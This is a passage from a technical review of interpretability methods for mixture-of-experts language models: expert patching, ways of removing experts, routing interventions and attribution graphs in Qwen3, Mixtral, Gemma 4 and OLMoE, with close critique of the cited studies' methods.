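The second patch restores one expert. An expert's contribution $c_i$ is the layer's output minus what the output would be without that expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, which have no shared expert, this is just $g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$ if the router selected the expert and zero otherwise. The patch adds the difference between the two runs to the noised layer output:

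$$\delta_i = c_i(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_i(x_{\text{noised}})$$

Adding $\delta_i$ for every expert that ran in either run would restore the clean layer output exactly.

The chosen expert had the highest average rescue among experts that ran on at least 64 of the 128 selection facts. Without this minimum, an expert that ran on only one or two facts could be chosen because its rescue happened to be high on them.

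Lu and colleagues define specificity as the chosen expert's rescue minus the average rescue of control experts, because a high rescue doesn't make an expert special if any other expert would have done as well. The controls are other experts that the router selected in the same layer for the same clean prompt. An expert that did not run has no clean contribution to restore, so beating it would mean little. Using the same prompt also keeps the comparison fair when some facts are easier to restore than others.

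### One expert in Qwen3, none in Mixtral

| Average over 128 test facts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Active experts | 8 of 128 | 2 of 8 |
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue from the layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue from the expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Specificity of the expert | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, patching expert 69 alone gives about half of the layer's rescue. Lu and colleagues also found that it outperformed the active expert with the closest gate weight by 0.459. The advantage was still 0.188 after they scaled both patches to the same length, so the size of expert 69's output does not fully explain it.

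The router selected expert 69 on 112 of the 128 selection facts, whereas an even spread would give it only eight. Although the expert runs on most of these prompts, the useful part of its output depends on the fact rather than being generic. When Lu and colleagues used a patch taken from a different fact, the average rescue was −0.032.

The effect is still modest. The noise lowered $\Delta$ by about 5.7 on average, so patching the layer reversed a sixth of that drop and patching expert 69 about a twelfth. The true answer never became the model's top prediction. Expert 69 ranked first on only 53 of the 115 facts where Lu and colleagues could rank all the active experts.

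In Mixtral, expert 6 did worse than the other active expert. Restoring both experts from the clean run gave a rescue of 0.461, as much as restoring the whole layer. That was 0.303 more than the average for eight other randomly drawn pairs. On the 70 facts where the noise had changed which pair was active, the clean-run pair also outperformed the other pairs that could be formed from the experts in the two runs, by an average of 0.176. Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect in Mixtral comes from the pair rather than a single expert.

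### What a successful layer patch leaves open

A layer patch restores the experts' summed output, so it can't show whether a rescue of 0.9 comes from one expert or from eight that contribute about 0.11 each. Zhuo and colleagues found that an SAE feature in Qwen3 usually gets about half of its input from one expert, but that doesn't establish which expert changes the answer.

The comparison with other pairs has the same limitation. Each of the two experts from the clean run appears in 6 of the 27 other pairs. If only these two experts matter and their effects add up, the other pairs would average 6/27 of the rescue, or about 0.10. The actual pair's rescue would exceed that average by 0.36, whether its two experts contributed equally or one produced the whole effect. The measured advantage of 0.303 is therefore about what one would expect in either case. The comparison among pairs from the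 two runs can't distinguish the cases either, because each clean expert again appears in the same number of alternative pairs.

Each fact in Mixtral may still depend mainly on one expert, provided that expert differs between facts. The selection procedure couldn't find such experts because it was designed to select one that helps across many facts. Lu and colleagues used only one random draw of noise per fact, so repeating the patches with fresh noise would help test this possibility. If the same expert in the pair gave the larger rescue every time for a given fact, that fact would depend mainly on that expert.

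Lu and colleagues suggest that the number of experts could explain the difference between the models, since each expert can have a narrower role when there are 128 than when there are eight. But they point out that the models also differ in architecture, tokenizer, training data and optimisation, and that each was tested on its own set of facts. With so many differences, comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the number of experts. A proper test would involve training several models on the same data and varying only the number of experts.

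Specificity itself also depends on how many experts are active. If a chosen expert supplies a share $p$ of the layer's rescue and the other $k-1$ active experts split the rest, then

$$\frac{\text{specificity}}{\text{layer rescue}} = p - \frac{1-p}{k-1}$$

With expert 69's share of 0.514 and eight active experts, this is 0.44, which matches the measured ratio. With two active experts, the same share would give 0.03. Expert 6 supplies 22% of its layer's rescue. With two active experts, that is less than its partner's share, but with eight it would be above the average share and the specificity would be positive. So a positive specificity in one model and a negative one in another doesn't by itself mean that the first model concentrates facts in fewer experts.

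### Three ways to remove an expert

Removing an expert can have at least three different effects, depending on what the layer does with the empty place. Suppose we remove expert A from a layer with experts A, B and C, where the router selects two. The exponentials of their router scores are 6, 4 and 1, so before the removal the router selects A and B, with renormalised gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At full weight, the outputs of A, B and C would raise the logit difference by 4, 1 and 6 respectively. Before the removal, the layer therefore contributes 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8.

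| After removing A | Gate weights | Layer's contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap | B 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.4 |
| Renormalise the remaining weights | B 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Let the router choose a replacement | B 0.8, C 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |

The loss is three times as large with a gap as with a replacement. Using a replacement can also change the sign of the effect. If C's output raised the logit difference by 12 instead of 6, the layer would contribute 3.2 with the replacement, and removing A would help the correct answer.

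Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, a method for deleting experts to save memory, derive the general formulas for the second and third cases. Let $y$ be the original layer output, $E_i$ the removed expert's output and $E_r$ the replacement's. Let $g_r$ be the exponential of the replacement's router score divided by the sum for the originally selected experts, which is 0.1 in the example. Holding the layer's input fixed, the output loses

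$$\text{gap: } g_i E_i \qquad \text{renormalised: } \frac{g_i}{1-g_i}\,(E_i - y) \qquad \text{replaced: } \frac{g_i\,(E_i - y) - g_r\,(E_r - y)}{1 - g_i + g_r}$$

If removing the expert leaves a gap, the loss depends only on that expert's own contribution. In the other two cases, it depends on how far the expert's output is from the layer's total. If the expert's output equals that total, removing the expert and renormalising the remaining weights changes nothing, however large its contribution was.

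Lu and colleagues measure the first kind. They define an expert's contribution without renormalising the remaining weights or routing to a replacement expert. The 0.463 for expert 69 is therefore the effect of restoring its contribution while leaving the others as they were in the noised run. It doesn't predict what Qwen3 would do if someone deleted the expert.

Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, deleted half of the experts in four other MoE models and let the routers choose replacements. They then compared keeping the gate weights that the full model would have used with rescaling them for the remaining experts. Average accuracy differed by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points, and each model did better with the convention used in its training. Qwen3 and Mixtral were trained with renormalised weights, so leaving a gap in the weights puts their layers in a state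 that never occurred in training.

Restoring an expert also shows only that its contribution is sufficient to recover part of a fact, not that it is necessary. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) removed one expert that Qwen3-30B-A3B often selects for religious words. On religious prompts, this lowered the probability of such words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing a control expert did, a difference well within the margin of error.

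Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed seven of the eight experts active for each token in OLMoE, one layer at a time. In the five early and middle layers they tested, the average loss rose by at most 0.083. In the last layer it rose by 0.431, but the median rise there was below 0.02, while loss on the worst 5% of tokens rose by more than 2.6. The average rise can therefore be near zero even when the missing experts were essential for a few tokens.

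### When an expert runs in only one run

Noise on the subject changes the input to the router, so the clean and noised runs may select different experts. In Mixtral, the selected pair changed on 70 of the 128 test facts. An expert that the router leaves out contributes zero in that run, which gives $\delta_i$ a different meaning in each case:

| Clean run | Noised run | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|
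| Selected | Selected | Updates the expert's output and gate weight |
| Selected | Not selected | Adds the expert's whole clean contribution |
| Not selected | Selected | Removes the expert's whole noised contribution |
| Not selected | Not selected | Nothing |

Suppose an expert has a gate weight of 0.3 in the clean run, and its output would raise the logit difference by 2.0 at full weight. In the noised run its output would raise it by 1.9, but its router score falls just below the cut-off, so the expert isn't selected. The patch then adds the full 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. If the expert had stayed selected with a weight of 0.28, the patch would have added only 0.6 − 0.28 × 1.9 = 0.068. The patch's effect is about nine times larger when the router drops the expert, even though the expert computes nearly the same thing in both cases.

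A large rescue can therefore mean that the noise damaged what the expert computes, or only that it stopped the router from selecting the expert. One could separate the two by also running the expert on the noised input when the router has not selected it:

$$\delta_i = \underbrace{g_i^{\text{clean}}\big(E_i(x_{\text{clean}}) - E_i(x_{\text{noised}})\big)}_{\text{change of content}} + \underbrace{\big(g_i^{\text{clean}} - g_i^{\text{noised}}\big)\,E_i(x_{\text{noised}})}_{\text{change of selection or weight}}$$

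In the example, the first term is 0.03 and the second is 0.57, so nearly all of the patch comes from selection. A simpler check would be to report expert 69's rescue only for facts where the router selects it in both runs.

The same problem affects the negative result for Mixtral, where the clean run selected expert 6 on only 83 of the 128 test facts. Expert 6's specificity was −0.081 on those 83 facts and −0.175 over all 128, so the other 45 must average about −0.35 and account for roughly 70% of the total. On those 45 facts, expert 6 had no clean contribution to restore, but the control expert did. Expert 6 still doesn't stand out on the facts where it ran, but the evidence that it is worse than its partner is weaker than the overall figure of −0.175 suggests.

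### Changing only the routing

The opposite design leaves every expert as it is and changes only which ones run. Yoon and colleagues used it to compare the router's choice with 32 alternative expert sets. They drew each set at random from the 32 experts with the highest router scores, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be drawn, and recomputed the gate weights.

The gain of about 20 percentage points at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B applied only to difficult tokens, the 6.9% on which the alternatives averaged 50% or less. On the 78.7% of tokens where the alternatives averaged above 90%, the best set gained 0.2 points, so the choice of experts hardly matters for most tokens. The gain on difficult tokens was 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in the middle. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, it ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points.

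The gain overstates what a better router could achieve, because it comes from choosing the best of 33 sets in hindsight. The rank of the router's own set is more informative. On the difficult tokens, that set was among the best ten in 36.7% of cases, compared with 30.3% by chance, so the router's choice was hardly better than a random draw from its own leading candidates.

To test whether training could improve routing, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favor the sets of experts that had worked better. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more competition problems for most of the attempt limits tested. The experts had not changed, so some of the earlier failures came from how the router selected them. But on difficult tokens, the gap between the router's set and the best one did not shrink; on the same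 text, it was 19.2 points before retraining and 21.9 after.

Routing can also push the output towards a topic. Athmaram and colleagues raised the router scores of experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B often uses for religious words. When these experts had a gate weight close to that of a typical top-ranked expert, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as normal. Forcing in random experts did not make religious words more likely. The effect disappeared when the gate weight was reduced to one eighth.

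The gate weights alone seem to matter less. *Beyond Routing* (2026) redistributes the gate weight among the selected experts in OLMoE, keeping the choice of experts, their outputs and the total weight fixed. Even when the redistribution is chosen in hindsight, the loss falls by only about 0.02.

Replacing a model's router scores can change its answer without transferring information from the input that supplied the new scores. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) asked nine MoE models whether a step in a worked solution was correct, and replaced the router scores with scores from another solution. Doing this in every layer shifted the judgement in all nine models. They then tested the same input with replacement scores from a correct step and from an incorrect step. Only gpt-oss-20b showed a reliable difference between the two.

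Du and colleagues also compared patches at a single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Patching in scores from an incorrect step made the model no more likely to call the step incorrect than patching in scores from a correct one (a difference of −0.007). The difference was 0.052 when they patched the MoE layer's output and about 0.66 when they patched the residual stream, which also carries information from attention and earlier layers. Lu and colleagues' patch from another fact follows the same logic and also suggests that the specific information is in the experts' outputs.

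The two designs could be combined on the CounterFact prompts by giving the noised run the clean run's expert selection and gate weights while each expert still receives the noised input. Any rescue would then come from routing alone, and the rest of the layer's rescue would require the clean content as well.

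## Attribution graphs in models with shared and routed experts

Patching an expert measures how much its output changes the answer, but it doesn't show which later parts of the model use that output. An attribution graph is meant to show this. In an MoE model, the analyst also has to decide whether to hide the router's choices inside a transcoder, hold them fixed, or include them as nodes in the graph.

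### Replacing the whole layer with one transcoder

A layer-wide transcoder predicts the MoE layer's output from its input, so it replaces the router, the routed experts and any shared expert together. The edges are then the same as in a dense model. For ordinary one-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the weight of the edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $v$ as

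$$A_{u \to v} = z_u\; d_u^{\top} J\, e_v$$

As before, $z$, $d$ and $e$ are activations, decoder vectors and encoder vectors. The matrix $J$ maps a vector written at the first layer to the resulting vector at the second, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads and normalisations.

This graph has no node for the routing decision, but it may still include some of the decision's effects, because the transcoder learns the whole map from input to output, including the changes that come from running different experts. If a Java expert runs only on Java code, the transcoder may learn a feature that responds to whatever makes the router select that expert. The edges into the feature then include some of the causes of the selection, but nobody can separate them from the causes of the expert's output.

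The transcoder also has to approximate a function with jumps. Suppose the layer's output jumps by a vector $\Delta$ where two experts' router scores tie. A transcoder with ReLU features is continuous, so its errors just before and just after the tie differ by $\Delta$, and at least one of them has length $\lVert \Delta \rVert / 2$ or more. A transcoder that keeps only its s largest features can jump too, but only where its own set of active features changes. In a layer with 128 experts, matching the router everywhere would mean matching the ties between 8,128 pairs of experts.

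On the prompt being traced, the error nodes exactly account for the difference between each layer's actual output and its reconstruction from the features. But they stay fixed when the analyst predicts the effect of an edit, so the prediction leaves out any part of an expert switch that the features don't capture.

Public tools now support this kind of graph for at least one MoE model. The best-known tool, the open-source library circuit-tracer, supported three dense models (Gemma-2-2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B) when Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen described it in 2025. Version 0.5.0 of PyPI's *circuit-tracer* package, which comes from a fork of the original library, also lists a cross-layer transcoder for the MoE model gpt-oss-20b. Its graphs contain features, error nodes, input tokens and output logits, but no router nodes. The library also lets users set features to chosen values and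 watch the output change. For gpt-oss-20b, users would need to know whether later routers can reselect experts during such a run, which the package description doesn't specify.

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the sparsity penalty favors cross-layer transcoders that skip steps in the model's computation. If a model computes one result in an early layer and uses it to compute another in a later layer, a faithful account needs a feature for each. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one early feature that writes both results, which gives the right output with fewer active features. In an MoE model, the attribution graph could then attribute a later expert's computation to an early feature.

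Consistent with this, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two dense models, the more a cross-layer feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

### Keeping the experts and freezing the gate

The second kind of graph keeps the experts and uses their neurons, or the features of per-expert dictionaries, as nodes. In the simplest MoE layer, neuron $j$ of expert $i$ adds $g_i\, h^{(i)}_j\, w^{(i)}_j$ to the output. With the gate weight frozen, its edge to a later unit $v$ is

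$$A_{(i,j) \to v} = g_i\, h^{(i)}_j\; \big(w^{(i)}_j\big)^{\top} J\, e_v$$

For a per-expert transcoder, the feature's activation and decoder vector replace $h^{(i)}_j$ and $w^{(i)}_j$. A neuron in Gemma 4's shared expert has no gate weight, so its edge has the same form without $g_i$. Gemma 4 normalises the routed and shared outputs separately and then normalises their sum, so the analyst has to include those normalisations in $J$ with their divisors frozen.

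For example, suppose a neuron has the value 2 and the product $w^{\top} J e_v$ is 0.5. Its edge is 0.1 if its expert's gate weight is 0.1, and 0.3 if the gate weight is 0.3. If the router doesn't select the expert, the neuron has no edges.

The frozen gate is a constant, so the graph attributes none of its value to earlier nodes. The graph shows what an expert did after the router selected it, but not why the router selected it. In the earlier toy example, where removing a feature switched the expert and so changed the output difference by −3, that feature would have no outgoing edges in a frozen-gate graph, and pruning would remove it.

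Neurons also need a rule for $e_v$, because an expert neuron multiplies two readings of its input and so has no single encoder vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a method called RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the prompt. Write the neuron's value as

$$h = \varphi\,(p \cdot x)(q \cdot x), \qquad \varphi = \frac{\sigma(p \cdot x)}{p \cdot x}$$

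RelP freezes $\varphi$. It also halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the input are multiplied, which is known as the half rule. The encoder vector for this prompt is then

$$e_v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi\,\big[(q \cdot x)\,p + (p \cdot x)\,q\big]$$

so that $e_v \cdot x = h$, and the neuron's incoming edges add up to its value. If the two readings are 3 and 2 and $\varphi$ is 1, the neuron's value is 6 and each reading gets a credit of 3. Without the half rule, each would get 6, and the total credit would be twice the neuron's value.

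This works well on dense models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues traced how the model matches a verb to its subject. They kept about 200 neurons and replaced the rest with their average values, and the model's preference for the right verb form was almost unchanged. In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had 257 neurons. The team picked out 23 with clear descriptions, including groups for Texas and for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group in the original model, the model named the capitals of other states.

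A neuron graph needs no training and, if it includes every neuron, no error nodes. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when graphs of dense Gemma models were limited to 10 to 100 neurons or features per token, error nodes made up less of the graph with Google DeepMind's transcoders than with neurons. Transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not have this advantage. In late layers, 56–61% of the transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B's graphs closely match single neurons.

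### Adding the routing decision to the graph

A third kind of graph would also include the router. Nobody appears to have published one, so the formulas here are derived from the earlier ones.

Let $a$ be the selected expert with the lowest router score and $b$ the unselected expert with the highest. The new node is the margin between them, $m = r_a - r_b$. With the normalisation's divisor $\rho$ frozen, an earlier feature or neuron $u$ has the edge

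$$A_{u \to m} = \frac{1}{\rho}\; z_u\, d_u^{\top} J\,\big(\tilde w_a - \tilde w_b\big)$$

where $\tilde w$ is a rescaled router vector, as before, and $J$ now covers only the route up to that normalisation. If the router has no bias term, the incoming edges add up exactly to the margin.

Suppose the two scores are 1.8 and 1.5, so the margin is 0.3:

| Source | Contribution to $r_a$ | Contribution to $r_b$ | Edge into the margin |
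|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for Java | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Feature for line breaks | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The line-break feature raises both experts' scores equally, so its edge is zero. Removing the Java feature lowers the margin to −0.2, so expert $b$ replaces expert $a$. The resulting change in $\rho$ doesn't affect the order of the scores.

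The margin's outgoing edges are harder to define, because an ordinary edge weight is based on a slope and misses the jump at an expert switch. The graph could instead show what would happen if the two experts switched places. With $g$ for their nearly equal gate weights, the switch would change the input to a later unit $v$ by about

$$g\,\big(E_b(x) - E_a(x)\big)^{\top} J\, e_v$$

To compute this, the analyst has to run expert $b$, which the model did not run. These edges would need a different colour or line style, since they describe a change that did not happen on this prompt and can't be added to the ordinary edges.

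One margin per router would also miss some changes in which experts are selected. A feature that mainly supports the top-ranked expert may have no edge into the margin between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, yet removing it could drop the top expert out of the selection. The graph would need a margin for each of the eight selected experts to capture such cases. In Gemma 4, this would add 240 nodes per token before pruning.

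Parts of this construction already exist. *RouterInterp* estimates how much each feature contributes to an expert's margin, and Li, Zhang and colleagues split router scores among earlier layers, but neither connects the results to the model's answer. The closest published precedent is *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used integrated gradients to trace expert activations in Qwen1.5-MoE back to attention heads, and attributed an average of 28% to specific heads.

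They also tested the link between heads and experts by intervening on the model. They measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank among the model's predictions. MRR is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Suppressing one head in layer 19 lowered the average gate probability of the top four experts by 54% and MRR by 29%. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run brought MRR back to 85% of its original value. If the head was still suppressed in that run, forcing the expert recovered about half of the lost MRR, and the head's other effects account for the rest.

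These results support the idea that attention heads influence the answer partly through routing, but the tracing is less convincing. The team's example runs from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, which is impossible unless they number heads and experts differently.

### Neuron graphs for Gemma 4

Shabalin and Piotrowski built frozen or partly frozen graphs of the second kind, with expert neurons as nodes. They first inspected a handful of graphs for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which runs 10 of 512 experts. In many layers, one routed expert seemed to dominate, and its neurons responded to similar themes. Neurons in the shared expert were also important, but most responded to unrelated things.

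To measure this, they used RelP to build graphs in Gemma 4 26B-A4B for 23 short prompts covering code, text in other languages, factual recall, continuing a sequence, and arithmetic. They then added up the influence of each expert's neurons, layer by layer.

Influence, as Anthropic's researchers define it for attribution graphs, counts indirect routes as well as direct ones. It starts from the absolute values of the edges and scales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total over all routes is

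$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if a neuron supplies 10% of a logit's input directly and 40% of the input to a second neuron, which supplies 30% of the logit's input, the first neuron's influence on the logit is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.22.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measure how unevenly influence is distributed among experts with the Gini index, which is 0 if every expert has the same influence and close to 1 if a single expert has it all. Within a layer, the index averaged 0.92. It fell to 0.62 when they divided each node's influence equally among the eight routed experts active on its token. If both figures cover all 128 routed experts, the index would be 0.92 if about 10 experts shared the influence equally and the rest had none, and 0.62 if about 49 did. The top two experts accounted for more than half of the routed influence.

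The comparison exaggerates the concentration, because a graph with few nodes can't spread its influence over many experts. Twenty routed nodes can belong to at most 20 experts, so the index is at least 1 − 20/128 = 0.84 however the nodes are distributed. Dividing each node among eight experts removes this limit from the baseline but not from the measured value. Shabalin and Piotrowski partly address the problem by repeating the calculation for layers with at least 20 routed nodes in every graph, where the index was 0.88 compared with 0.55. A fairer baseline would keep each node whole and assign it at random to one of the eight experts active on its token.

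More surprisingly, the shared expert held more than half of the influence in most layers. In the last five layers (25 to 29), pruning removed every routed node. The shared expert has 2,112 neurons, while the eight active routed experts together have 5,632, so the shared expert would have only 27% of the influence if every active neuron counted equally.

### Undercounted or unimportant?

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the way they construct the graphs may be at fault, or that the routed experts may matter less in some layers.

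One possible fault is the treatment of the gate. Arora and colleagues developed their rules for attention, normalisation and the activation function on dense models, which have no router. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they use RelP but don't specify how they handle the gate weight. They could have frozen it, as RelP freezes attention patterns, or applied the half rule, since the gate weight and the neuron's value both depend on the input and are multiplied together.

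The choice matters because the half rule would give a routed neuron only half the credit for its contribution and pass the other half to the router's inputs. Gemma 4's shared expert has no gate, so it would keep all its credit. If the shared and routed experts contributed equally, the graph would attribute two thirds of their combined influence to the shared expert and one third to the routed experts.

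The influence measure could also favour the shared expert, because it ignores the sign of each contribution. Suppose two shared neurons contribute +5 and −4 to a logit and a routed neuron contributes +1. Each group adds 1 in total, but the shared expert gets 90% of the influence. RelP has a related bias when it runs on a single prompt, because it multiplies the gradient by the neuron's whole activation rather than by the difference between its activations on two prompts. A shared neuron that is equally active on every token can therefore get a lot of credit, even though it doesn't help the model tell one prompt from another.

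Pruning can then remove every routed neuron from the graph, even when their combined influence is large. If 20 shared neurons each have 3% of the total influence and 400 routed neurons each have 0.1%, the routed experts together have 40%, but a graph limited to the 20 most influential nodes would contain none of their neurons. Some limit on graph size is hard to avoid. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds transcoder graphs from only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

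Two other possible faults don't explain the last layers well. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) points out that a version of RelP that ignores routes through later feed-forward layers gives too little credit to neurons that act through them. Any graph with a frozen gate also omits expert switches in later layers. Layers 25 to 29 have the fewest layers after them, and layer 29 has none, so if these omissions were the main problem, routed nodes should be missing mostly from early layers.

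Some evidence suggests that late routed experts do matter. Yoon and colleagues found that choosing better experts in the last layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts, substantially raised the probability of difficult tokens. In Gemma 4, Xu and colleagues found that replacing experts in two or three of layers 17, 21 and 25 changed the logit difference between two answers by an average of 0.40. Layer 25 is one of the layers without routed nodes in the graphs, but the average doesn't show how much of the change came from that layer, and the prompts were different from those used for the graphs.

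The direct test is to replace the routed output in layers 25 to 29 with that from another prompt, do the same with the shared output, and compare how much each replacement changes the answer. Both replacements should come after the two outputs have been normalised separately. Deleting one output would be misleading, because the layer normalises the total again, which would enlarge whatever remained. If replacing the routed output hardly changes the answer on the 23 prompts, the routed experts matter less there. If it changes the answer about as much as replacing the shared output does, the graphs undercount the routed experts.

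Running the test twice, once with later expert sets allowed to change and once with them fixed, would show how much of any undercounting comes from missing expert switches. For layer 29, both versions must give the same next-token result because no router comes after it. If the routed output still had a large effect there, any undercounting would have to come from the scoring or the pruning.

A quicker check is to compare the lengths of the two normalised outputs. After normalisation, each output's length depends mostly on its learned scale and varies little between tokens. If the routed output were only a tenth as long as the shared output in the last five layers, the routed experts would probably matter less there. Similar lengths would make undercounting more likely, though the direction of each output also matters.

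### Removing shared and routed experts from Qwen1.5-MoE

Li, Wang and colleagues offer evidence on shared experts from a different kind of attribution. They score each expert neuron by how much its contribution raises the log probability of the correct answer. With $u$ for the residual stream before the MoE layer and $v$ for what the neuron writes, the score is

$$\log p\big(\text{answer} \mid u + g_i\, v\big) - \log p\big(\text{answer} \mid u\big)$$

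Like a frozen-gate graph, this score includes the gate weight but attributes no effect to the routing decision. It measures only the direct effect on the answer, so it favours neurons in late layers over neurons that act through other neurons.

Removing experts gives more informative results. Qwen1.5-MoE normally runs its shared expert and the four top-ranked routed experts. Li, Wang and colleagues tested smaller combinations on prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of".

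| Experts that run | Correct answer in the top ten | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked routed expert only | 0% | 0 |
| Two top-ranked routed experts only | 0% | 0 |
| Shared expert only | 3% | 0.01 |
| Shared expert and second-ranked routed expert | 4% | 0.01 |
| Shared expert and top-ranked routed expert | 82% | 0.59 |
| Shared expert and two top-ranked routed experts | 83% | 0.63 |
| Shared expert and four top-ranked routed experts (normal) | 85% | 0.63 |

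Neither the shared expert nor the top-ranked routed expert can do the task alone, but together they do nearly as well as the full model. Their effects therefore aren't additive, and can't be described by giving each expert a percentage of the credit. So even if the shared expert really has most of the influence in the Gemma 4 graphs, the model may still fail without the routed experts.

However, these combinations are extreme. If the team applied them in every layer, as seems likely, small errors would build up through the model, and later layers would receive inputs unlike any in training. A score near zero would then show that the model had broken down, but not which part of the task the missing expert performed. Removing the shared expert from one layer at a time would be a less disruptive test.

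Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that shared experts do basic work, such as recognising that "Canada" is a country, and that routed experts refine the result. The removals don't test this division, because their results would look the same if the shared expert supplied the capital and the routed expert identified the country. Shabalin and Piotrowski observed that shared neurons respond to many unrelated things, which is consistent with shared experts having a general role but doesn't establish what that role is.

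The team also argues that a shared expert makes a model more robust. For each kind of fact, they blocked the ten routed experts that contained the most high-scoring neurons.

| Kind of fact | MRR in Qwen1.5-MoE, before and after | MRR in OLMoE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 |
| Capital of a country | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
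| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 |
| Category of an object | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 |

OLMoE, which has no shared expert, lost more than Qwen1.5-MoE on four of the five kinds of fact. The exception was capitals, where OLMoE lost 24% and Qwen1.5-MoE lost 44%, so Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert did not make up for the missing routed experts. The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's loss on capitals as 76%, but 0.76 is its MRR after the drop.

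The comparison can't isolate the shared expert's contribution, because the models also differ in depth, training data and number of experts. Training two otherwise identical models, one with a shared expert and one without, would be a better test. The results for capitals do show that routed experts can be important in a model with a shared expert. Qwen1.5-MoE has 24 layers, and its five top-ranked experts for capitals are all in layers 18 to 22. But blocking those five lowered MRR only to 0.68, so most of the loss came after the team blocked the next five as well.
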